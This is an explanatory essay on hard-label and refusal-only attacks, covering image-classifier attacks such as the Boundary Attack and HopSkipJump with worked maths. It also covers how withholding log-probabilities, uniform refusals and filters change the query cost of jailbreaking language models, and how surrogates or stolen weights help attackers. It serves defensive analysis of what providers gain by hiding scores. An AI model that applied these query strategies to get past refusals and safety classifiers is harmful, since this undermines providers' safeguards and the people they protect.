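# Hard-label and refusal-only attacks: what providers gain by withholding log-probabilities

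## What an attacker can learn from a model's reply

In a hard-label attack, the attacker tries to make an AI system fail while seeing only its final decision, without a score. If the system is an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, the attacker looks for a small change to the picture that produces a wrong name. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. If the system is a large language model, a program that writes text, the attacker usually looks for a jailbreak, a wording that gets the model to give an answer the provider trained it to refuse. A refusal-only attack gives the attacker even less information, because each query returns only one bit, which shows whether the model refused.

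Most early attacks needed either the model's inner workings or the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) objected in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that deployed systems rarely reveal either. A language model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, and the provider can return many of these probabilities, a few or none. OpenAI and Google have both reduced what they return since 2023. Withholding probabilities removes information that an attacker could use to guide the attack, and how much the attacker loses depends on what each kind of reply contains.

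### From scores to labels and text

A classifier takes an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label it can give. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

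A hypothetical image classifier has three labels: wolf, dog and fox. For a photograph of a wolf, it computes the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the classifier outputs "wolf". The natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. They hold the same information as the probabilities, but engineers prefer them for text because the probability of a long passage is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

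A language model does the same thing with a far longer list of labels. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the list as 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model uses the text so far to compute one logit for each token on the list, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The reader sees only the token picked at each step, not the probabilities. Some interfaces also offer a logit bias, a setting that lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax.

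An attacker on the wolf classifier wants to know how far a picture is from getting another label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, express this as a single number. Write $F_c(x)$ for the probability of label $c$ on input $x$, and $c^*$ for the label of the original picture. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, the number is

$$S(x) = \max_{c \neq c^*} F_c(x) - F_{c^*}(x).$$

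The attack succeeds when $S$ is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $S$ equals zero, meaning the original label ties with its strongest rival. The wolf photograph has $S = 0.30 - 0.60 = -0.30$. If the attacker specifically needs the label "fox", they subtract the highest of the other probabilities from the probability of "fox", and the photograph starts further below zero, at −0.50.

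### Levels of access

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attackers on machine learning systems as "white-box" if they have full knowledge of the system and "black-box" if they can do little more than send queries, with a range of gray-box cases in between. But black-box attackers can be in very unequal positions, and a finer scale has five steps.

An attacker with the most access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With these, the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the slope of $S$ for every pixel value, in one backward pass through the network. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the gradient shows which way to move each one and how much the move will affect $S$. The attacker can do this without querying the deployed system.

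At the next lower level of access, the interface returns all the probabilities but not the slopes. For the wolf photograph, it returns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The attacker can still estimate the slopes by changing the picture slightly, querying again and comparing the probabilities. This is called a score-based attack.

Top-k access gives probabilities for only the *k* most likely labels. With *k* = 2, the reply is wolf 0.60, dog 0.30. In this three-label toy case, the attacker can subtract to find that "fox" has probability 0.10. In a model with 100,000 tokens, that 0.10 would be spread over the other 99,998, and an attacker interested in one of them would not see its probability until it reached the top two. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose interface returned every logit; providers instead offered log-probabilities for the top few tokens.

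With a hard label, the model returns only "wolf". The attacker learns least of all when the reply shows only whether a picture was blocked. Suppose a website uses the classifier to block pictures of wolves and accept all others. If an altered picture gets through, the attacker knows that the label is no longer "wolf", but not whether it is "dog" or "fox".

### Why a graded signal helps

Suppose the attacker tries three small alterations of the photograph. The table gives the reply to each at four levels of access.

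| Access | Original | Alteration A | Alteration B | Alteration C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities (wolf, dog, fox) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.39, 0.09 | 0.66, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.09 |
| Top-1 with probability | wolf 0.60 | wolf 0.52 | wolf 0.66 | dog 0.47 |
| Hard label | wolf | wolf | wolf | dog |
| Refusal only | blocked | blocked | blocked | accepted |

Alterations A and B both fail, but A raises $S$ from −0.30 to −0.13, while B lowers it to −0.41. An attacker who sees probabilities drops B and builds the next attempt on A. With hard labels, the two failures look identical, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the hard label shows only the sign of $S$, which changes only at the decision boundary. Hard-label attacks on images therefore go to the boundary first, where tiny changes flip the answer, and some of them estimate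 a gradient there from many yes-or-no replies.

Text makes this harder because, as NIST notes, it is discrete, so an attacker can't move a sentence a hundredth of the way towards another sentence, as they could with a picture. A language model's refusals also tend to look alike. Two refusals can match word for word while the probabilities behind them differ widely, and only an attacker with log-probabilities would notice the difference.

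Information theory offers a common unit for all these replies. One label out of three carries at most 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. A refusal signal carries at most one bit, and usually much less, since a reply that the attacker can predict teaches little: if 99 attempts in 100 fail, the average reply is worth about 0.08 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, argue that the number of queries an attacker needs grows as

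$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate and $I$ is the number of bits that one reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know. They present this as a strict lower limit. It is safer to treat it as a rule of scale, because a noiseless answer to a yes-or-no question settles that question in one query, whatever $\varepsilon$ may be.

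Their measurements fit the rule well, since doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries an attack needed. They attacked seven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with up to 2,000 queries per attempt and three kinds of goal: jailbreaks, the recovery of hidden instructions, and the recovery of text that a model had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who saw only the written answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw logits needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's visible reasoning needed a few dozen. Only attacks that adapted to each reply benefited. Logits made no difference to attacks that repeatedly paraphrased a request, because those attacks didn't use them.

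So a first estimate is that hiding scores makes a language model about ten times harder to attack. This estimate comes from older models and a loose test of success, in which a jailbreak counted if a moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful, whether or not the reply was useful. It also compares logits with full written answers, which give an attacker much more information than a bare refusal.

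Whether a tenfold increase in queries stops an attacker depends on the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can send. Chen and colleagues list three limits on this budget: platforms charge for each query, cap the request rate (Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019), and may treat a burst of near-identical queries as fraud.

### Three sources of a refusal

Unlike a classifier's label, which has one source, a refusal from a commercial language model can come from at least three places. An attacker who sees only whether the model refused can't tell which one produced the refusal.

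How a model was trained affects what an attacker can learn from its reply. OpenAI describes its older method as teaching the model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. With GPT-5, the company moved towards training that allows a safe partial answer. This makes the absence of a refusal a less reliable sign that an attack worked, because the reply may still leave out everything the attacker wanted.

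The other two sources are filters, separate classifiers that score a text for harm and block it above some threshold. An input filter checks the request, and if it blocks it, the attacker learns nothing about how the model would have answered. An output filter checks the model's answer and can block it even after the model has complied. An attacker may therefore make progress against the model's training but still see the same refusal as before, because a filter blocked the attempt. Providers combine these defences. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse.

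A block can depend on the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from a team at Anthropic, uses as its baseline a classifier that judges the exchange as a whole. The paper's new system combines external classifiers with linear probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it works. This system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000.

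Can an attacker tell which part acted? In a consumer product, often not. The notice that OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes is a general one, and it does not show whether the question or the draft answer set off the check. Developer interfaces give away more, because honest programmers need to know why a call failed:

- Under Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error, and a blocked answer returns a normal response with the finish reason "content_filter".
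- Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives classifier refusals their own stop reason and a policy category such as "cyber", while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. That separates classifier from model, though not question from answer.
- OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* assigns the error code "cyber_policy" to requests that its safeguards stop.
- Google's *Safety and content filters* uses different codes for blocked prompts and blocked answers, and its configurable filter can return scores as well. In one sample reply, a blocked answer carries a harm probability of 0.954 and a severity of 0.434.

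The Google sample includes a graded signal with the block, so it gives an attacker more than refusal-only feedback. The filter that produces this signal is off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, and it returns no scores when off. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) advises providers to make all refusals look alike, since an attacker who can see which component blocked a request can work on the components one at a time.

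A model's threshold for refusing can also change during an attack. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users flagged as high risk. The same request may then succeed from one account and fail from another, and if an attacker's request succeeded yesterday and is refused today, the threshold may have changed in between.

### Surrogates and stolen weights

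An attacker who gets poor feedback from the target can develop an attack on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the target. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate to build the attack, then sends the finished attack to the target. An attack made on one model transfers if it succeeds on another.

According to NIST, some researchers train a surrogate on the target's own replies, and others build attacks against a group of independent models without querying the target. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which attacks built on such a group succeeded against the target up to 100% of the time in certain scenarios. They also note that training a surrogate usually takes data like the target's own, and that a provider can weaken transferred attacks by training the target on adversarial examples made with other models. Researchers only partly understand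 why attacks transfer between models. NIST points to findings that models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, which suggests that a surrogate should help more the closer it is to the target.

The closest surrogate would be a stolen copy of the target's weights. A thief who only wants the model's answers can get them from the copy, without any filter. The deployed system is still worth attacking if it has something the copy lacks, such as access to other people's files or accounts. The thief can compute gradients and every probability on the copy, and run as many unobserved trials as their computers allow, but the deployed system gives them only what any customer gets, which may be a bare refusal. An attack that works perfectly on the copy can still fail on the deployed system, because the provider may have trained the model further since the theft, or may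 block the attack with filters, which are separate programs that the thief may not have.

How much a provider gains by withholding log-probabilities therefore depends on two quantities. The first is how many more queries an attacker needs, or how many more attempts fail, when replies reveal labels instead of probabilities, or refusals instead of labels. The second is how much of that disadvantage the attacker can offset with a surrogate model, which may be anything from an unrelated public model to an exact copy of the target.

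## The Boundary Attack and the first measured price of hiding scores

In 2017 and 2018, researchers studying image classifiers first measured what an attacker loses without scores. The 2017 attack showed that labels alone are enough to fool a large classifier. In 2018, researchers counted the queries needed to attack a single model at three levels of feedback. Newer attacks need far fewer queries than these.

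Until then, an attacker who saw only labels had poor options. According to Brendel and colleagues, moving a picture in a random direction until its label changed took a very visible change, orders of magnitude larger than other attacks needed. Training a surrogate model on the target's labels worked for handwritten digits, but nobody had shown that it worked for varied photographs.

### How the Boundary Attack works

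The Boundary Attack starts with a picture that is already across the decision boundary from the original and gradually makes it more like the original. Most attacks start from the original and look for a way across, but hard labels give no guidance there. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the starting picture is random noise, redrawn until the classifier gives it a label other than the original's. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a particular label, the starting picture is a real picture of that class.

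The attack then repeats one step many times. It moves the picture a short way in a random direction, then corrects the move to keep the picture as far from the original as before. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the picture a small fraction of the way to the original and queries again. It keeps the new picture if the label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

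A made-up picture with two pixels shows how this works. The original has brightness values (100, 100), and the classifier labels it "wolf". The classifier labels a picture "dog" whenever the first pixel is above 150, but the attacker doesn't know this rule. The attack starts from (160, 180), which is labeled "dog" and lies √(60² + 80²) = 100 units from the original. Each sideways move is 20% of the current distance, and each inward move is 10%.

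| Step | Sideways move to | Reply | Inward move to | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (174.5, 166.7) | dog | (167.1, 160.0) | dog | kept, distance 90 |
| 2 | (154.0, 172.0) | dog | (148.6, 164.8) | wolf | dropped, distance still 90 |
| 3 | (177.5, 145.7) | dog | (169.8, 141.1) | dog | kept, distance 81 |

In step 1, the attack moves 20 units at right angles to the line between the picture and the original, to (176, 168). That point is slightly too far out, so the attack pulls it back to a distance of 100 from the original, at (174.5, 166.7). In step 2, the random direction leads towards the boundary, and the inward move crosses it, so the attack returns to (167.1, 160.0) and tries again.

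Six queries have reduced the distance from 100 to 81. The nearest "dog" pictures lie just past (150, 100), about 50 units from the original. The attack drifts towards them because sideways moves in that direction leave more room to move inward.

The attack also adjusts the sizes of its moves. If a picture sits close to a flat boundary, about half of random sideways moves should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, so the attack shortens its sideways moves. If half or more do, it lengthens them, as it would after the three successes in the table. It shortens the inward moves if too many fail, and stops when they have shrunk almost to nothing. Foolbox, a software library that includes a reference version of the attack, starts both kinds of move at 1% of the distance and changes their sizes by a factor of 1.5.

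With two pixels there are only two ways to move sideways, but a colour picture with 150,528 pixel values has far more. Almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one, so each successful step gains little. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack also discards every rejected move, even though a rejection gives some information about where the boundary lies.

### Small changes at a high query count

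Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They measured the squared change per pixel value and took the median over 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. The table compares the untargeted attack on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with two attacks that use gradients. A forward pass is one prediction, or one query for an outside attacker, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

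| Attack | Median squared change | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (gradients) | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini & Wagner (gradients) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack (labels) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

On all three ImageNet classifiers in the study, the Boundary Attack found smaller image changes than the Carlini & Wagner attack, though DeepFool's were smaller still. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's changes were larger than Carlini & Wagner's on every dataset, but always less than twice as large. Given enough queries, an attacker with only labels could therefore do about as well as one with the weights.

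The figure of 1.2 million queries overstates how many a practical attack would need, because the researchers let the attack run until it could make no more progress. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the final change on ResNet-50 is less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store. An attacker can stop much earlier. One targeted example started from an image of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people would clearly see a cat and no trace of the Dalmatian, but the classifier still labeled the image "Dalmatian".

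Chen and colleagues later ran the Boundary Attack with fixed query budgets on an ImageNet classifier. When any wrong label counted as success, the typical change was about 24 brightness levels after 1,000 queries, 21 after 5,000 and just under 2 after 20,000. Targeted attacks were much harder and still needed a change of about 27 levels after 20,000 queries. On small images, their own method, HopSkipJump, matched the Boundary Attack's 20,000-query results with only 1,000 queries.

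Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises more than 500 brands and another that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. An attempt succeeded if the model returned a different name or none.

These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers. For a few pictures, including Shell and SAP logos, the attack found changes as small as those for ImageNet. Most others needed a squared change between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures. The paper shows five successes for each model, enough to establish that the attack can work on a commercial service, but it gives no success rate or query count.

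### Defences that hid the gradient

The Boundary Attack also exposed a weakness in some defences of the time. These relied on gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker but barely moves the decision boundary. Pictures that fool the model therefore still exist, about as close to the originals as before, and the attacker has lost only the usual way of finding them.

A well-known example is defensive distillation. It uses a version of softmax that divides every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature:

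$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains one network at a high temperature $T$, then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 when deploying the second network.

When trained with $T = 100$, the wolf classifier from the previous section needs logits 100 times larger than before (179, 110 and 0) to produce probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At $T = 1$, these logits give "wolf" a probability that falls short of 1 by about 10⁻³⁰. The slope of the training loss, which gradient attacks usually follow, is then almost zero. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which is the largest, so the boundary between labels stays exactly where it was.

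Brendel and colleagues write that the defence cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then applied the same attacks to the logits instead of the probabilities, and the success rate returned to almost 100%.

The Boundary Attack needed no such repair, since it uses neither gradients nor probabilities. On MNIST, it had to change images only about 8% more to fool the distilled network than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it had to change them about 50% more, so distillation may have given some protection there. A simple gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, failed completely on both distilled networks, which made them look far safer than they were.

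Adversarial training actually moves the boundary, by including adversarial examples in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on MNIST, allowing it 50,000 queries per picture and a change of up to 30% of the brightness range in each pixel. It succeeded on 99% of pictures against a distilled network, but on only 11% against an adversarially trained one.

Hiding a model's scores resembles gradient masking, because every input that fooled the model before will still fool it. Hiding scores protects the provider better in one respect. An attacker with the weights can get around distillation by reading the logits, but a customer who never receives the scores has to make up for them with more queries.

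### Three levels of feedback on one classifier

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues counted those queries. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78% accuracy, and chose a random target label for each image. An attack succeeded only if the classifier returned the target label. It could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels out of 255.

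With all the probabilities visible, the attack tries to raise the probability of the target label $t$. It adds faint random noise to the picture in $n = 50$ different patterns $u_i$, sends each noisy copy to the classifier, and estimates the gradient as

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \, P(t \mid x + \sigma u_i),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The patterns come in opposite pairs, so the sum leans towards whichever of the two gave the target a higher probability. The attack moves every pixel slightly in the direction of the estimate, cuts off any change beyond the 5% limit, and repeats. At 50 queries per estimate, the median attack took 231 rounds. Measuring the slope one pixel value at a time would have taken 536,406 queries for a single gradient.

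If the reply contains only the top label and its probability, this method can't start, because the target label is not the top label for the original picture. The researchers got around this much as the Boundary Attack does. They started with a picture of the target class and allowed it to differ from the original by up to 50% of the brightness range. They then tightened that limit in steps of 0.1 percentage points or less until it reached 5%, using gradient estimates to keep the target's probability high. Whenever the target lost first place, the attack backed off and tried a smaller step.

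With labels alone, the attack doesn't get even that one probability, so it substitutes a score that it computes itself. It makes 50 copies of the picture, changes the pixels of each copy by tiny random amounts, and counts how many copies still get the target label. If 30 of the 50 do, the picture's score is 0.6. A picture well inside the target's region keeps its label under almost any small change, while one near the edge often loses it, so the score roughly measures how secure the label is.

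The table gives the results and converts the query counts into money and time. The cost column applies the price that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one of Clarifai's image filters, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, after 2,500 free queries. The time column uses Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute.

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
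| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 | $6,500 | 25 hours |

Hiding all but the top probability made the attack take about four times as many queries. Hiding that probability too multiplied the number by another 54, so the label-only attack took about 234 times as many queries as the attack with full probabilities. The success rate fell much less. It was 93.6% with the top probability and 90% with labels alone, but the researchers ran the label-only attack on 100 pictures instead of 1,000, so the 90% could be off by about six points and the two rates may not differ at all.

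The remaining score doesn't have to be a true probability. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that published no full list of its labels and returned a varying number of them, with confidence scores of unknown meaning. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but was labelled "dog" by the service with a score of 91%. They had to allow changes twice as large as in the main experiment, and they show only this one example. Still, it suggests that a provider gains little by replacing probabilities with another number that rises and falls with them.

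### Why the ratio belongs to 2018

The label-only attack needs 234 times as many queries, but most of that ratio comes from one of the attack's settings, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding scores alone. To estimate a gradient, the attack needs a score for each of 50 noisy pictures, and each score takes 50 queries. A gradient therefore takes 2,500 queries, compared with 50 when the classifier returns the top probability. The choice of 50 queries per score accounts for a factor of 50 in the measured 54-fold gap between those two cases.

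Taking fewer samples would make the estimate noisier. Even with 50 copies, the measured share that keeps the target label has a typical error of seven percentage points when the true share is about half. The Boundary Attack works without approximating a probability in this way.

*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the same work, shows how much the number of queries depends on the algorithm. Its attack used the ten highest probabilities and needed 104,342 queries on average. A few months later, the improved attack used only the highest one and needed a median of 49,624. A few very long runs can push an average far above the median, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the attack with more information did not need fewer queries.

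Later attacks narrowed the gap much further. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collected published results for Inception-v3 with the same 5% limit on each pixel. The Square attack, which uses scores, needed 197 queries on average and succeeded on 99.7% of pictures. *RayS* (2020), which uses only labels, needed 748, about four times as many, and succeeded on 98.9%.

Some of the fall from 234 to 4 comes from an easier task, because these later attacks accepted any wrong label. The two averages come from separate papers, but both papers defined success as a wrong label within the pixel limit, and neither required it within a fixed query budget. Mahmood and Rathbun warn that papers reporting success rates often define success differently.

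The gap has not narrowed steadily, because attacks that use scores have improved too. According to *SurFree* (2020), query counts had not yet fallen to a comparable degree for hard-label attacks. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) put 29 query-based attacks through the same tests in *BlackboxBench* and found that label-only attacks became more successful and efficient between 2017 and 2022. Score-based attacks also improved, especially from 2022, when new methods combined them with surrogate models.

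Each of these query counts comes from one particular attack, so it is only an upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs. A better score-based attack would increase the ratio and a better label-only attack would reduce it, even if the provider revealed the same information. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries that label-only attacks need, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents another method for doing so.

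## HopSkipJump: estimating a gradient from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards the information in the moves it rejects. HopSkipJump, the 2019 attack by Chen and colleagues, instead tries many random moves from a single point on the boundary and uses all the replies, including those to failed moves, to estimate the gradient of $S$.

### One round of the attack

Like the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump starts from a picture on which the attack already succeeds. Here $x^*$ is the original picture, and $\phi(x)$ is +1 if the attack succeeds on picture $x$ and −1 if it fails. Each query gives one value of $\phi$. Each round has three stages.

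1. **Search for the boundary.** The attack queries the picture halfway between the current one and the original. The reply shows which half of the line contains the boundary, and the attack halves that part again. It stops just on the successful side, at a point $x_t$. The paper's stopping rule for a picture with $d$ pixel values is a gap of $d^{-3/2}$ times the length of the line, which takes about 26 queries for a picture with 150,528 values.

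2. **Estimate the gradient.** The attack draws $B$ random directions $u_b$, each of length 1, moves a tiny distance $\delta$ from $x_t$ in each direction, and queries. It then averages the directions, with a plus sign for each success and a minus sign for each failure:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

3. **Take a step.** The attack moves from $x_t$ in the direction of $\hat g$, deeper into the successful region. In round $t$ it first tries a step of length $\xi_t = \|x_t-x^*\|/\sqrt{t}$, and halves it until the new picture succeeds.

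The next round begins with another search along the line to the original, which brings the picture back to the boundary. One full cycle is therefore

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha_t x^* + (1-\alpha_t)\left(x_t + \xi_t\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|}\right),$$

where the search chooses $\alpha_t$, the fraction of the way back to the original.

The search always stops slightly inside the successful region, so successes tend to outnumber failures in stage 2. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average reply $\bar\phi$ from each reply and dividing by $B-1$ instead of $B$. The paper's Theorem 3 shows that this makes the estimate less noisy whenever the imbalance exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt{B}$, the amount expected from chance.

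### A worked example

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section outputs "dog" whenever the first pixel is above 150, and "wolf" otherwise. The original image is (100, 100), and the attack again starts from (160, 180), 100 units away. The true gradient points in the direction (1, 0), but the attacker doesn't know that.

The attack halves the line seven times, which brings the picture to (150.2, 166.9), just on the "dog" side and 84 units from the original. It then tries four random directions with $\delta = 2$.

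| Direction | Picture queried | Reply | Sign times direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | (151.4, 168.5) | dog | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | (148.6, 168.1) | wolf | (0.80, −0.60) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | (150.7, 165.0) | dog | (0.28, −0.96) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | (148.2, 166.3) | wolf | (0.96, 0.28) |

The last column averages to (0.66, −0.12), which points only 10 degrees away from the true gradient. Both failures helped because reversing them gave two more arrows that point into the "dog" region.

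In the first round, the step is as long as the distance to the original, 84 units, and moves the picture to (232.4, 151.9). The classifier still outputs "dog", so the attack accepts the step. Seven more halvings along the line to the original bring the picture to (150.7, 119.9). It is now about 54 units from the original, compared with 50 for the nearest "dog" pictures. The whole round takes 19 queries.

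### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove two main results about the method, and both have conditions that a real attack doesn't fully meet.

Theorem 1 concerns the cycle of steps and returns, but assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient. It also assumes two classes, a twice-differentiable $S$ whose gradient changes at a limited rate, and a gradient that never shrinks to zero on the boundary. The step length must be $\|x_t-x^*\|\,t^{-q}$, with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1. Let $r_t$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradient at $x_t$ and the line from the original to $x_t$. The theorem then gives

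$$0 \le 1 - r_t \le c\,t^{\,q-1}$$

for some constant $c$, so the two directions gradually line up. They line up at the boundary point nearest to the original, but they can also line up at other points, so the attack may settle on a picture that isn't the closest. The algorithm itself uses $q = 1/2$, which the theorem just excludes. In the researchers' tests, this choice did better than fixed steps or steps that shrank faster.

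Theorem 2 concerns the gradient estimate. If $x_t$ lies exactly on the boundary and the gradient of $S$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ nearby, then the expected value of $\hat g$ satisfies

$$\cos\angle\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\nabla S(x_t)\right) \ge 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\|\nabla S(x_t)\|^2}.$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, the right-hand side approaches 1. The paper sets $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$, which cancels the $d^2$ in the bound. For an ImageNet picture that differs from the original by 24 brightness levels per pixel value, the test moves change each value by about one six-thousandth of a level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so an attacker who has to upload them needs a larger $\delta$. This may not weaken the attack much. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, who adapted HopSkipJump to random replies in *PopSkipJump* (2021), enlarged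 $\delta$ by several orders of magnitude on small images, and the results barely changed as long as the classifier's answers were consistent.

Theorem 2 describes the average over infinitely many random draws, but an attacker has only one batch of $B$ replies, so we also need to know how close one batch comes to that average.

### How accurate the estimate is

Suppose that $x_t$ is exactly on the boundary and the boundary is flat at the scale of $\delta$. Let $g$ be a vector of length 1 along the true gradient. For convenience, give every coordinate of $u_b$ an independent standard normal value. In high dimensions this is almost the same as drawing a direction from a sphere, apart from a change of scale. Each random direction then splits into two parts,

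$$u_b = z_b\,g + w_b,$$

where $z_b$ is a standard normal number and $w_b$ is at right angles to $g$. The reply depends only on $z_b$: the attack succeeds if $z_b$ is positive and fails if it is negative.

Multiplying $u_b$ by the reply turns $z_b$ into $|z_b|$, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. All $B$ queries therefore push the estimate forwards along $g$. The sideways parts $w_b$ are unrelated to the replies, so they largely cancel. In each of the $d-1$ sideways dimensions, the average has variance $1/B$, so the total sideways length is about $\sqrt{(d-1)/B}$. The cosine is the forward length divided by the total length:

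$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi+(d-1)/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{B}}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}} \quad\text{if } B \ll d.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive a more general version that also covers noisy replies and points slightly off the boundary.

An attacker who sees scores can measure $z_b$ itself, up to a constant factor, and multiply each direction by that instead of by its sign. The forward part then averages $z_b^2$, which is 1, and the sideways variance is still $1/B$. The cosine becomes about $\sqrt{B/d}$. To get the same cosine from labels, the attacker needs

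$$B_{\text{labels}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\,B_{\text{scores}} \approx 1.57\,B_{\text{scores}}.$$

So at the boundary, an attacker who loses all the magnitudes needs only 57% more queries. The increase is small because even precise measurements along 100 test directions give almost no information about the other 150,428 dimensions of an ImageNet picture. The table gives the cosines after 100 queries.

| Pictures | Pixel values | Labels | Scores |
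|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

A cosine of 0.021 means the estimate is 88.8 degrees away from the true gradient. It is still useful because the steps are long. Suppose the picture is at distance $D$ from the original, and the nearest point of a flat boundary is $0.02D$ from the original. A step of length $D$ with a cosine of 0.02 takes the picture $0.02D$ past the boundary. The line back to the original then crosses the boundary halfway, so even with the sideways drift, the new distance is about $0.7D$. As the picture gets closer to the nearest point, the attack needs better estimates to keep improving, so it uses $100\sqrt{t}$ directions in round $t$.

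The factor of 1.57 applies only to rough estimates. With exact scores in $d$ independent directions, an attacker can solve for the whole gradient, while averaging $d$ signs gives a cosine of only 0.62 with the true gradient. To reach a cosine of 0.9, the attacker needs about $0.8d$ scores or about eight times as many labels ($6.7d$). On large images, HopSkipJump's gradient estimates are far less accurate than that.

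### What the calculation leaves out

The gradient estimate starts from a picture on the decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels must first find such a picture, while one who sees scores can learn from the first query on the original picture.

On an ImageNet picture, HopSkipJump uses only about 26 queries a round to return to the boundary, compared with 100 for the first gradient estimate and over 600 for the estimate by round 40. The attack can run about five rounds with 1,000 queries and about 43 with 20,000. The starting picture can be a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues start their targeted attacks from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and warn that such a start can trap the attack in a poor solution.

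This account also leaves out curvature. If the boundary bends within the distance $\delta$, the signs no longer depend on $z_b$ alone. A smaller $\delta$ avoids this, but if $\delta$ is much smaller than the gap left by the search, every test move succeeds and the replies carry no information.

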